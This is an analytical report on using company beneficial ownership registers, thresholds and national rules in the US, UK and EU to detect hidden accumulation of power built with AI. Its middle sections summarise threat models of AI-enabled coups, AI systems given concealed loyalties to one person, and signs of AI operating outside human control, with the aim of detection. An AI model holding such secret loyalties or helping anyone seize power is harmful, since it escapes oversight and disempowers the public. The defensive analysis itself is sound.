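# Company ownership records as an early warning of hidden power built with AI

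## What beneficial ownership records are and why they exist

Beneficial ownership records identify the people who really own or control companies. Most countries can find out who formally holds a company's shares, but that holder may be another company, or someone acting for a person who wants to stay hidden. Governments began to demand information about the people behind these holders because criminals were using companies to hide money. Police forces, tax offices and banks are still the main users of the records.

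A newer idea is to use the same records as an early warning of hidden accumulation, in which one person or group secretly gains control of many organisations. Artificial intelligence makes this somewhat more urgent, because it could do the management and paperwork that once required a large staff, any of whom might have revealed the owner. Nobody appears to have published a test of ownership records for this purpose.

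### An invented company and its owners

Ferris Freight is an invented company that runs lorries and warehouses. The shareholders on its records are another company, Quill Holdings, with 70% of the shares, and an accountant, Tom Adair, with 30%. Quill and Adair are the legal owners, meaning they are formally recorded as holding the shares.

Neither Quill Holdings nor Adair decides anything at Ferris Freight. Quill is a shell company, meaning a company with little or no business of its own that someone uses to hold assets or other companies. It has no staff, no customers and no office beyond a mailbox, and Marta Olsen owns all its shares. Olsen also controls and profits from Adair's 30%, because he has privately agreed to vote as she instructs and pass the dividends on to her. That makes Adair a nominee, a person or company that holds shares or an office on behalf of someone else. A beneficial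 owner is the natural person (the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company) who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the papers. Olsen is the beneficial owner of Ferris Freight, though she isn't on its list of shareholders.

None of this is necessarily illegal. Many families keep their businesses in separate holding companies, and some owners just want privacy. An ownership chain is the series of companies between a person and the company they own. Olsen's has a single link, but others run through several countries, with nominees at more than one point, and an outsider may need help from each country's authorities to trace the whole chain.

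### The international definition

Most countries base their definition of a beneficial owner on that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), explains that under this definition a beneficial owner is a natural person who "ultimately owns or controls a customer", or for whom someone else carries out a transaction. The term also covers anyone with "ultimate effective control" over a company or a trust. A company can have several beneficial owners, but it cannot be one itself because a beneficial owner must be a natural person.

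A person can therefore be a beneficial owner either by holding shares or by controlling the company in some other way. If Olsen sold every share but kept a private right to choose Ferris Freight's directors, she would still be a beneficial owner, through what lawyers call control by other means. A list of shareholders would not show that kind of control. It gets into an official record only if someone declares it or an investigator uncovers it.

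The definition of ownership includes the word "customer" because the task force first worked out the concept for banks, which had to know whom they were really dealing with.

The FATF (2012) recommendations, last amended in June 2026, now require more of governments than that. Under Recommendation 24, which covers companies and which the task force tightened in March 2022, countries must make sure their authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on beneficial owners, either from a register or by another mechanism. "Accurate" means that someone has checked the owner's identity and status against reliable, independent evidence. "Up to date" means that the information is corrected within a reasonable period after a change, and Berkhout and Fernando give a month as an example. Countries must also stop companies from issuing new bearer shares, which belong to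 whoever physically holds the certificate, and must guard against the misuse of nominees.

The task force cannot legislate, but it sets the standard and assesses countries against it. The results have been poor. By February 2022 assessors had examined 120 countries and jurisdictions under the earlier version of Recommendation 24. They rated none compliant, 37 largely compliant, 65 partially compliant and 18 non-compliant, according to Berkhout and Fernando. On a separate test of whether the measures worked in practice, no country got the top grade and 56 got the lowest.

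### The 25% threshold

Most national laws set a reporting threshold, usually 25%, and require a company to declare anyone whose share of its ownership or votes is above it. The task force's definition sets no threshold.

The 25 percent threshold was in European law by 2005. Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which governed the checks that banks made on customers, holding "25 % plus one share" was enough to make someone a beneficial owner. The directive's articles do not explain the choice. One plausible reason is that in many countries a holder of more than a quarter of the votes can block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority, but that is a guess.

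After that the number spread, largely because new rules copied it from older ones. British regulations of 2007 used a test of more than 25%, and the UK government adopted the same definition when it planned its register of owners, according to the law firm McDermott's *Plans for UK Public Register of Company Beneficial Ownership*. The task force mentioned 25% in a footnote to an interpretive note. Most registration laws then adopted it, according to Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that studies financial secrecy. An earlier post by Tax Justice Network (2017) found the same figure in the standard that tax offices use to exchange banking information, and called the definition of a beneficial owner the "Achilles heel" of the whole system.

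The European Parliament's *Money laundering* (2012) summarises a review in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, considered lowering the threshold from 25% to 20%. In an outside study, a significant number of the businesses and national authorities surveyed opposed the change because they expected higher compliance costs and little benefit. The Commission had received no other evidence that the threshold needed changing. That was a reasonable way to decide how hard banks should look for launderers, but the summary does not address whether 25% is low enough to reveal one person with modest stakes in a great many companies.

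Small differences in a threshold's wording also matter. If four sisters each hold exactly 25% of a company, a rule of "25% or more" covers all of them, but "more than 25%" covers none. With five equal holders, both rules miss everyone unless the law combines the stakes of people who act together, as the British plan did. When nobody meets the threshold, the company may name a senior manager instead, as many in Luxembourg have done. Thresholds can be lower, as in Myanmar's register of mining, oil and gas companies, which opened in 2020 and covers anyone with 5% or more.

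### Who files, who checks and who reads

To get this information, governments have relied on banks and lawyers to know their clients, on companies to know their own owners, and more recently on registers to which companies must report. Most now combine these approaches, and by 2019 the task force was advising that any single one was largely insufficient.

The oldest record is the company register, the state's list of companies. Whoever sets up Ferris Freight files its name, legal form, address and directors with the registrar, and under the task force's standard anyone may read these basic facts. Shareholders are listed separately in the shareholder register, which the company normally keeps at its registered office, though some countries also collect it centrally. Registrars have traditionally recorded what companies sent them and investigated little of it. Even when accurate, both records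 deal with legal owners, so an official who looked up Ferris Freight would find Quill Holdings and Adair.

The official would look for Olsen in a beneficial ownership register, a government database of the beneficial owners that companies declare. The company, or a professional acting for it, files the declaration. In Panama, the firms that act as companies' resident agents do this. The company registrar, the tax authority or the financial intelligence unit (the national agency that receives reports of suspected financial crime) may keep the register. U4's *Beneficial ownership registers*, a survey from an anti-corruption research centre, lists what campaigners want in each entry: name, date of birth, an identification or tax number, addresses, nationality, country of residence, and a description of how the person owns or controls the company. Countries differ widely in how they check entries.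 Errors can start with the declaration, which depends on what the company knows and is willing to admit. Police, tax offices and financial intelligence units can read these registers. Banks often can, and in some countries journalists or the general public can too.

Private businesses hold the rest of the information because the law requires them to ask for it. Banks and other regulated businesses must run checks, known as customer due diligence, on their customers and their customers' owners. The 2005 European Union directive imposed these checks on banks, insurers, accountants, notaries, estate agents, casinos, firms that set up companies for others, and lawyers handling certain transactions. These businesses had to run the checks when they took on a customer, handled a one-off transaction of €15,000 or more, suspected laundering, or came to doubt what a customer had told them earlier.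 Later EU laws have replaced the directive but kept the basic procedure.

If Ferris Freight opens a bank account, the bank first identifies the company and confirms its identity from independent documents. It then identifies the beneficial owner by understanding the chain through Quill and, if Adair is honest, learning about his agreement with Olsen. It must also take adequate measures to verify the owner's identity, with more effort where the risk seems higher. It asks what the account is for, then monitors payments to see whether they fit the business the customer described. If the bank cannot establish who the owner is, it must turn the company away or close the account, and must consider telling the financial intelligence unit.

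Such a message is a suspicious activity report, which a regulated business sends to the authorities when it suspects crime. The financial intelligence unit reads it and can pass the matter to the police, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Public supervisors check that businesses meet these duties. However, the 2012 review that the European Parliament summarised found that lawyers in particular reported little compared with financial institutions. Lawyers often assemble ownership chains, so they are well placed to notice a strange one.

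### How the registers came about

International organisations were discussing the misuse of companies by the late 1990s, and the task force has had requirements on ownership since 2003, but most central registers are much newer. In June 2013 the G8 governments met at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland and agreed on principles to prevent this misuse, according to the UK's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The G20 adopted its own principles in 2014. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) notes that the EU's fourth anti-money-laundering directive, of May 2015, required every member state to set up a register. At first a member of the public needed a "legitimate interest" to see one. In 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked from a Panamanian law firm that had set up offshore companies for clients. The scandal helped campaigners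 make their case, and at an anti-corruption summit in London that year 21 countries promised to explore or establish registers. The UK became the first country to open one to the public. In 2018 a fifth EU directive told member states to open their company registers to everyone by January 2020, although the EU's highest court later restricted that access. Tax Justice Network counted 34 jurisdictions with registration laws in the 2018 edition of its Financial Secrecy Index and 97 in the 2022 edition. The laws still differ considerably, and Ates, Knobel and colleagues (2025), in *The Transnational Legal Ordering of Beneficial Ownership Registration*, argue that the international rules remain too unsettled to deal effectively with the misuse of companies.

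### Tracing a suspect and finding one

The people who designed these systems had particular crimes in mind. The British government expected openness about company ownership to help it tackle tax evasion, money laundering and terrorist financing, and to improve the investment climate (Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, *Transparency & Trust*, 2013). Investigations of such crimes usually start with a name. A police officer suspects a person and wants to know which companies they own, or suspects a company and wants to know who owns it.

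Tax Justice Network's *Proposed Amendments to the EU AML Package* (2022) calls the bank checks "reactive" for this reason, and gives the example of a man named John. If a bank discovers that John is behind a corporate customer and is already on a sanctions list, it should refuse the business. If the authorities later catch the company in wrongdoing, they can prosecute John only if they know he was in charge. In both cases the suspicion came from another source, and the ownership record connected it to a person.

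Early warning lacks that first step, because nobody suspects Olsen and so nobody has a reason to look her up. An analyst would have to go through every company's records, notice that she is the beneficial owner of a surprising number of them, and decide whether that was cause for concern. The rules make this harder because each declaration covers one company and the ownership threshold applies to each company separately. Under a 25% rule, a person with 20% of fifty companies and no other means of control would appear in none of the fifty declarations. A bank would also have trouble spotting the pattern, because it sees only its own customers.

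U4 does, however, count detecting wrongdoing among the purposes of registers, along with letting journalists and campaigners look for it. A suspicious activity report can also bring the authorities a name that is new to them, and these reports are probably the closest thing the present system has to an early warning. But the bank employee who writes one is looking for signs of crime, such as payments that make no sense for the business. If Olsen bought Ferris Freight with lawful money, as the fortieth company in a series, and ran it well, its account would show no such signs.

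## Deciding what to look for when control is built with AI

Before a warning system can flag Marta Olsen, someone has to decide what about her is cause for concern. Owning forty companies is legal, and plenty of people do it. The concern comes from recent writing about AI and political power, most of which deals with soldiers and governments and only touches on companies. Applying that writing to company ownership is the weakest step in the case for a warning system.

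### Why seizing power has taken so many people

The fullest statement of the threat is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse or tell a journalist. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

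AI could remove this obstacle if it became good enough to do those people's jobs. The paper is about systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond what existed when it was written in April 2025. With such systems, a leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI that obeys one person. Someone at an AI developer could also give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to serve their users while working for somebody else. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves, leaving everyone else unable to match them.

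In *Extreme power concentration*, a separate article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar makes the same point about large projects in general. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an operation that size has to persuade its workers that it is at least acceptable, but an AI workforce would not need persuading. Hadshar also describes an economic path to power, in which a small group becomes rich enough to influence governments or bypass them.

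Stead and Hobbs set a high threshold in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Company records could help only while they are still gaining power, because people will know once most of them have been disempowered, and a warning is useless once the result is entrenched.

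Forethought comes closest to describing a hidden business empire in a passage about secretly building an army. Today that takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice and stop it, but automated design and manufacturing could do the work without people. In one scenario, an AI company builds a huge base of factories and robots, and its chief executive turns them to making weapons when the government tries to break the company up. Everyone can see that company growing, however, so the argument applies to a hidden owner only in that fewer helpers means fewer people who could reveal the secret.

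### How much secrecy AI would buy

As a rough calculation, suppose that each of Olsen's forty companies needs three people to run it, that all 120 know she is behind the group, and that each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them talks within the year is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. If AI did most of the work and only six people remained, the chance would be about 6%.

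The figures are invented, and they overstate how much AI would help, because most of Olsen's managers would probably never have heard of her. Owners have long used nominees, lawyers and holding companies to hide their ownership from their own staff. If only ten of the 120 knew the truth, the chance of a leak would be about 10% even without AI. So AI would help mainly by replacing the few people who have to know, such as those who choose which companies to buy, move the money and coordinate the group.

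### What AI agents could do in 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were already running small businesses in 2026. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one of the three businesses, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a longer series of trials by the company Andon Labs. The trials began with a vending machine in the offices of the AI developer Anthropic, and within a year Andon Labs' agents were running shops and cafés. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed people by phone and made an offer. A café in Sweden passed a government labour inspection.

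The agents also made mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Another agent lost track of its orders when about 25 journalists sent it dozens of requests at once. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said at a Fortune magazine conference that the simpler the business, the better the AI does. He guessed that AI would be able to run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He has a product to promote, so his guesses may be optimistic, but someone quietly collecting small, simple businesses wouldn't need AI that could run Walmart.

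There is also some evidence on negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent that traded belongings for them without a human approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the researchers gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them, so those who did worse apparently didn't notice. The agents also had to find suitable goods among more than 500 listings, which is loosely similar to finding companies to buy, but evidence that agents can pick good takeover targets is much thinner.

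AI could also help disguise an empty company. Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026) describes a service that promises to run a tiny company without human intervention, with a website, a product, automated payments, a mailbox and sales messages. An investigator can see today that Quill Holdings has no staff or customers. A service like NanoCorp could make such a company look busy for very little money.

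AI developers could make their systems refuse to help people build hidden power. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and to refuse to assist with coups, and in Lichtenberg's account an Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter that told it to treat a request as officially approved. But holding shares through another company is legal, so a law-abiding agent would have little reason to turn down Olsen's paperwork. Forethought acknowledges that some preparation for seizing power looks like ordinary legal activity and might stand out only over many sessions, so it wants developers to log and review how people use their systems.

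### Four routes to control and the traces they leave

Ownership records are best at showing control gained by buying companies or stakes in them. When Quill buys into Ferris Freight, the shareholder register changes, and the company has to declare Olsen if her share passes the reporting threshold. A competition authority may also review a large purchase. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the CMA can review a deal only if the target's UK turnover passes a set level or the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service. Forty small purchases in unrelated markets could each fail to meet either condition.

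Founding many AI-run companies leaves the earliest trace, because a company doesn't legally exist until someone registers it. But a new company has no power, and its papers look like those of any other start-up. Some lawmakers want to make such companies easier to set up. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a proposed law that would allow AI agents to manage businesses and points to a big question about transparency. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, covers what appears to be the same plan, under which a company would need only one human. It is not obvious who would count as the owner.

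Companies run by copies of one agent might share habits that reveal the connection. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, list shared quirks of language, similar web addresses and the same default cloud provider among the signs that could identify AI systems operating outside human control. They rate this method medium for both feasibility and detection value. They were not looking for hidden human owners, so its usefulness for finding them is a guess.

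Someone could also gain control of other organisations without owning any shares in them, by making them depend on their AI services, contracts or loans. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns about customers who cannot easily switch, exclusive partnerships, and suppliers that choose who gets the most capable models. But it also found plenty of competition. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. With that much choice, secretly making an economy dependent on one model looks difficult. Dependence on a specialised product seems more plausible, for example if most small hauliers in a region used the same scheduling software and one person controlled the firm that sold it.

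The fourth route is influence inside a state or an AI developer. A person could place allies in important posts, win government contracts, or benefit from AI systems with concealed loyalties. Forethought thinks that leaders of AI projects are best placed to arrange such loyalties, and that outsiders could find these loyalties very hard to detect. To look for them, auditors would need access to the inside of the model, its training data and ideally the history of the code used to train it, none of which company registers hold. Procurement records and budgets may show which suppliers a ministry has come to rely on. Bollinger and colleagues rate these records high for feasibility and medium for value in detecting institutions that have drifted under the influence of AI.

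| Route | Legal record | Who holds it | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying companies or stakes | Shareholder register, ownership declaration above the threshold, merger filing for some large deals | The company, the ownership register, the competition authority | Within about a month if the law is strict and the filing honest. A false declaration may stand for years |
| Founding many AI-run companies | Registration papers, ownership declaration, bank checks | The company register, the ownership register, the bank | At the start, before the company has any influence |
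| Making others depend on AI services, contracts or loans | Private agreements, entries for secured loans in countries that register them | The parties, a loan register, a competition authority if it asks | Soon after signing for registered loans. Other agreements may surface only in an investigation |
| Gaining influence inside a state or AI developer | Appointments, procurement records and budgets, plus training records and audits for AI systems | Government bodies, the developer, its auditors | With the appointment or contract. A concealed loyalty may never appear |

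A fifth kind of record, held by cloud providers, lies outside company law. Anyone who runs hundreds of companies with AI needs a source of computing power. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most capable agents depend on a small number of cloud providers, so traffic to those providers is the best place to watch for AI that has escaped control. The same providers might notice one customer paying for the management of a great many businesses. They would see much less if the customer ran the AI on its own machines.

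### Influence without control: Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's decision of March 2025 on Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a good test of how well officials can detect control that doesn't come from owning shares. Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, putting in $1 billion in July 2019, $10 billion in January 2023, and further sums in 2021 and 2024. But it had no right to appoint a director, its voting rights mostly covered the usual protections for a financial investor, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's day-to-day management.

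British merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The middle level is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy, including its commercial aims and strategic direction. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy without determining it, for instance through a right to veto proposals. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and judges each relationship by how it works in practice.

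Officials can consider votes, board seats, supply contracts and loans. In AI cases they have also looked at commitments to buy computing power, distribution agreements and prospects for working together. They ask whether any of these makes the AI developer so dependent that the other party can influence or control its commercial policy.

The officials examined three sources of OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Internal documents showed Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence, although OpenAI later raised money from others. Microsoft had also been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. From January 2025 it had only a right of first refusal on new capacity, but it remained the exclusive supplier for the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Finally, it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual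 property.

The CMA looked closely at the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. It then hired Altman, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and supported his return, which OpenAI announced four days after the dismissal. The CMA found that Microsoft had been influential, but Altman, the executive team and the staff had each played an important part.

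The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so the CMA saw no change of control that it could review. Not every AI partnership gives even that much influence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral AI, another developer. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes a CMA director, Joel Bamford, cautioning that the OpenAI decision was not "a clean bill of health", and adds that critics linked it to a changed political climate.

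The timing of the CMA's review is discouraging for anyone who wants an early warning. The CMA had not thought the 2019 deal worth investigating, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. By the time it took an interest, the legal period for reviewing that deal had passed. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the official case page, shows that it invited comments in December 2023 and announced its decision almost fifteen months later, even though the partnership was public knowledge. The CMA also had internal documents, which proved important because the companies' accounts differed. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, while Microsoft acknowledged that it did.

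A beneficial ownership register would not have helped, because it names natural persons, and Microsoft is a listed company whose influence came from money, computing power and licences. A hidden owner could use similar contracts to influence much smaller businesses, which a competition authority is unlikely to spend fifteen months examining.

### The likeliest suspects are already well known

Forethought thinks an AI-enabled coup would most likely come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials, who all hold their power openly. A president who orders the army's AI systems to obey him personally doesn't need a nominee owner, and a chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model hasn't changed who owns the company, so ownership records would add little in either case. Someone with a limited budget who is mainly worried about these people should probably spend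 it on auditing AI systems and making sure no one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup, both of which Forethought recommends.

Ownership records could still help in a few cases. Well-known people can have secret business interests. A minister, for example, might own part of the firm that supplies AI to the ministry. Forethought suggests that a head of state could misuse procurement to build a personal guard. It would then be useful to know who owned the companies supplying the guard.

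Ownership records are most useful when whoever is seeking power has no prominent office, such as a private investor, a criminal group or someone acting for a foreign government. Forethought mentions foreign adversaries as a possible source of secret loyalties, but considers the leaders of AI projects a greater risk. So a warning system based on ownership would mostly cover one of the less likely versions of the threat. It may still be worth building if it costs little, since the records already exist for other reasons.

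### Would people notice anyway?

A sceptic might still doubt that anyone could gain serious power through companies without being noticed, because rivals study their competitors, tax officials read accounts, and suppliers talk. Hadshar makes a similar point, that power might stay distributed because people who have it now will fight to keep it. Size is another obstacle, since a group rich enough to push governments around would have to be enormous by present standards. Hadshar points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP.

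However, Hadshar says the powerful will resist newcomers only "if they are able to tell what's going on". People may notice several companies without noticing that they have the same owner. If one person controlled a fifth of a country's lorries through thirty firms of equal size, each firm would have less than 1% of the market, and a competition official who trusted the declared owners would think the industry was healthy. Hadshar also expects people who seek power to hide what they are doing, and fast AI progress to make events harder to follow. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker model didn't realise they were getting worse prices. This offers a little support, but those people were colleagues selling things like ping-pong balls and a used bike.

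The sceptic is probably right about the later stages. People would notice if thirty haulage firms all raised their prices or refused the same customer in the same week, and an owner who never used the firms together would have gained money but not much power. The early stages are harder to notice, because the owner can buy firms and wait. A warning system is worth having only if it gives earlier warning than gossip, journalism and ordinary competition enforcement. Nobody seems to have measured how long hidden groups usually go unnoticed, though past cases of secret accumulation give some idea.

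### The pattern a warning system should seek

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that researchers lack an aggregate index, or set of indicators, for tracking how AI shifts power.

The definition of what to look for should not mention AI. Ownership records don't show whether software or people run a company, and a hidden empire run by people would be just as worrying. AI changes how many cases to expect and how quickly each might grow.

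The target is one person, or a group acting together, gaining the ability to determine or materially influence the policy of a growing number of organisations in several sectors, while hiding from the authorities that the same person or group is behind them. "Determine" and "materially influence" have the CMA's meanings, so control through a contract counts as well as control through shares.

Let R be the number of organisations that a person can control or materially influence, and V the number of those that an official could connect to that person from existing declarations and filings. The number of hidden organisations is then H = R − V. The warning system is meant to find people for whom H is large and rising, and whose hidden organisations are spread over several sectors.

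Suppose Olsen controlled 22 companies a year ago and now controls 40, in six sectors, and has declared only five of them throughout. Her H has risen from 17 to 35, which is the pattern. An openly run conglomerate with 40 subsidiaries has an H of zero, however quickly it grows, and so does a fund manager with declared stakes in a thousand companies. A family that keeps three shops in an undeclared trust has an H of 3 that never changes. Olsen's H would also be zero if she had truthfully declared all 40 companies in different countries' registers and nobody had added them up. Joining the registers would immediately reveal how many companies she controls, and officials might well want to know, but she would not be hiding her control.

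Nobody can observe R directly, so officials would have to infer it from clues, such as the same nominee, address or lender appearing behind companies that claim to be unrelated.

Counting only control through shares, which the records show best, would make the system look better than it is. Suppose Olsen owned 25 of her 40 companies and controlled the other 15 through software contracts and loans. A system that found only those 25 would miss more than a third of the companies she controls. It would also miss anyone who worked entirely through contracts, and the narrower definition wouldn't count that as a miss.

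## Choosing the records and learning who may see them

To find Olsen's 35 hidden companies, an official needs records that connect her to them, and ownership registers are the obvious place to start. For each register, it helps to know who must file, who is exempt, how soon changes must appear, and who can search in bulk, meaning across all companies at once. Bulk search matters more for early warning than for ordinary police work, because looking up one company at a time might help an official confirm an existing suspicion about Olsen but would never give them a reason to suspect her.

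In late 2026, countries differed widely in what ownership information they collected and who could see it. The United States had stopped collecting nearly all of it, and most European Union countries were late in introducing new rules on access. Britain still let anyone download almost all of its records.

### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to give law enforcement a national database of the people behind companies. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, wrote the rules, which took effect on 1 January 2024. About 32 million companies had to file, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Under the original rules, each company had to report anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it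 or had substantial control over it, even without shares, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Rule Fact Sheet*.

Existing companies had a year to file, companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and later ones had 30. FinCEN listed 23 kinds of exempt organisation, including banks, many nonprofits, listed companies and large operating companies. Large operating companies were broadly those with more than 20 full-time employees and $5 million of sales in the country. Ferris Freight, with its lorries and warehouses, might have been exempt. Quill Holdings has no staff, so it would have had to name Olsen.

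The database was never open to the public. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards Final Rule* let federal agencies search it directly if they certified that they needed the information for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work and gave specific reasons. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, and foreign police had to ask through a federal agency. Banks needed the company's consent. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) notes that a bank would submit one company's details and get back its current owners, with no open-ended searches, whereas federal agencies could also see past owners. Treasury staff had the widest access, including for intelligence and analysis, so the Treasury was probably the only place where somebody could have searched for people like Olsen without already having a name.

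FinCEN had estimated that the first year's filings under the Corporate Transparency Act would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour, and opponents sued. Two federal judges in Texas blocked the rules nationwide, in December 2024 and January 2025. The government got both orders lifted while it appealed, but by then a new administration had taken office, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against US citizens and companies. FinCEN followed with an interim rule on 26 March, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

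The interim rule exempted every company created in the United States and excused foreign companies from naming any owner who is a US person. About 20,000 of 32 million companies still had to report. A final rule made the change permanent on 14 August 2026. A foreign company that registers to do business in a US state must still report its owners who are not US persons within 30 days, and report any changes within the same time. A foreign buyer can avoid this requirement by setting up a company in Delaware instead.

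The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the rule would relieve small businesses "without compromising our national security". To exempt US companies, Bessent had to find that their reports "would not be highly useful" in detecting or prosecuting money laundering, terrorist financing, tax fraud and similar offences. The Treasury therefore had no particular reason to consider whether the reports might reveal a lawful but hidden accumulation of power.

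FinCEN also announced that it would delete, all at once, what US companies and US persons had already reported. Lopez Kurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained* that the Act requires FinCEN to keep each company's information for at least five years after the company ends. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share of exempted businesses at 99.9% and expects FinCEN to finish the deletion by February 2027. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, nobody outside the agency knows whether it has begun. The Act itself is still law, since the Supreme Court declined earlier that month to hear two challenges to it, as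 Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. The filings could therefore return if the states win.

The old filings would be worth keeping even if nobody had to update them. A warning system can detect that Olsen went from 22 companies to 40 only by comparing last year's records with this year's. A future government that revived the database after the purge would have no earlier records to compare with new filings.

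American banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule too. New York has its own disclosure law for limited liability companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes it as narrower than legislators first intended.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has published a register of people with significant control since 2016. A private company must name anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or has significant influence or control in some other way. It has 14 days to report a change. Listed companies are exempt because stock market rules already require their large shareholders to disclose their holdings. Anyone can search the register or download all of it for free, and so count the companies that have declared a particular person. Companies House, the registrar, has had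 stronger powers to question and remove entries since March 2024, according to its *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). It has also begun to verify owners' identities.

British private companies also file the names of their shareholders, however small the holding, and update the list once a year. If Olsen held 20% of fifty British companies in her own name, these lists would show all fifty. The lists are harder to use because Companies House publishes them only inside individual filings, not in its bulk data. They also name only legal owners, such as Adair.

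Since 2022, a foreign company that owns land in the UK has had to name its beneficial owners in a separate public register, the Register of Overseas Entities, and update its entry every year. If Quill were a foreign company that owned a warehouse in Leeds, it would have to register. If it owned only shares, it would not have to register, and Ferris Freight would have to declare Olsen.

Trusts are the most private part of the British system. Trustees hold property for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries. The UK Government (2026) set out the rules in a letter to a parliamentary committee. A company must name any trustee who holds more than 25% of it, but must name a beneficiary only if that person can exercise significant influence or control over the trust. Most trusts must also list their beneficiaries with the tax authority, but outsiders can see that list only if they show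 a legitimate interest.

Details of trusts connected to overseas entities are easier to get. An applicant usually needs no special reason to ask about a single overseas entity, but must show a legitimate interest to ask about more than one, so someone checking whether the same person is behind several companies has to justify the request. The government says it will extend trust registration to all overseas trusts that hold UK land, and that a review of asset ownership will look at trusts as a whole.

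### The European Union

Campaigners made good use of Europe's public registers. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, used Slovakia's register to find that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026).

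In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2018 rule that had opened company ownership registers to everyone. It held that public access violated the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because a potentially unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's material and financial situation. The Court did not think the fight against money laundering justified this. It accepted that journalists and civil society organisations who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, but at least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, journalists included. Fourteen formally kept theirs open, though many of these charged fees, demanded identification or released records one at a time.

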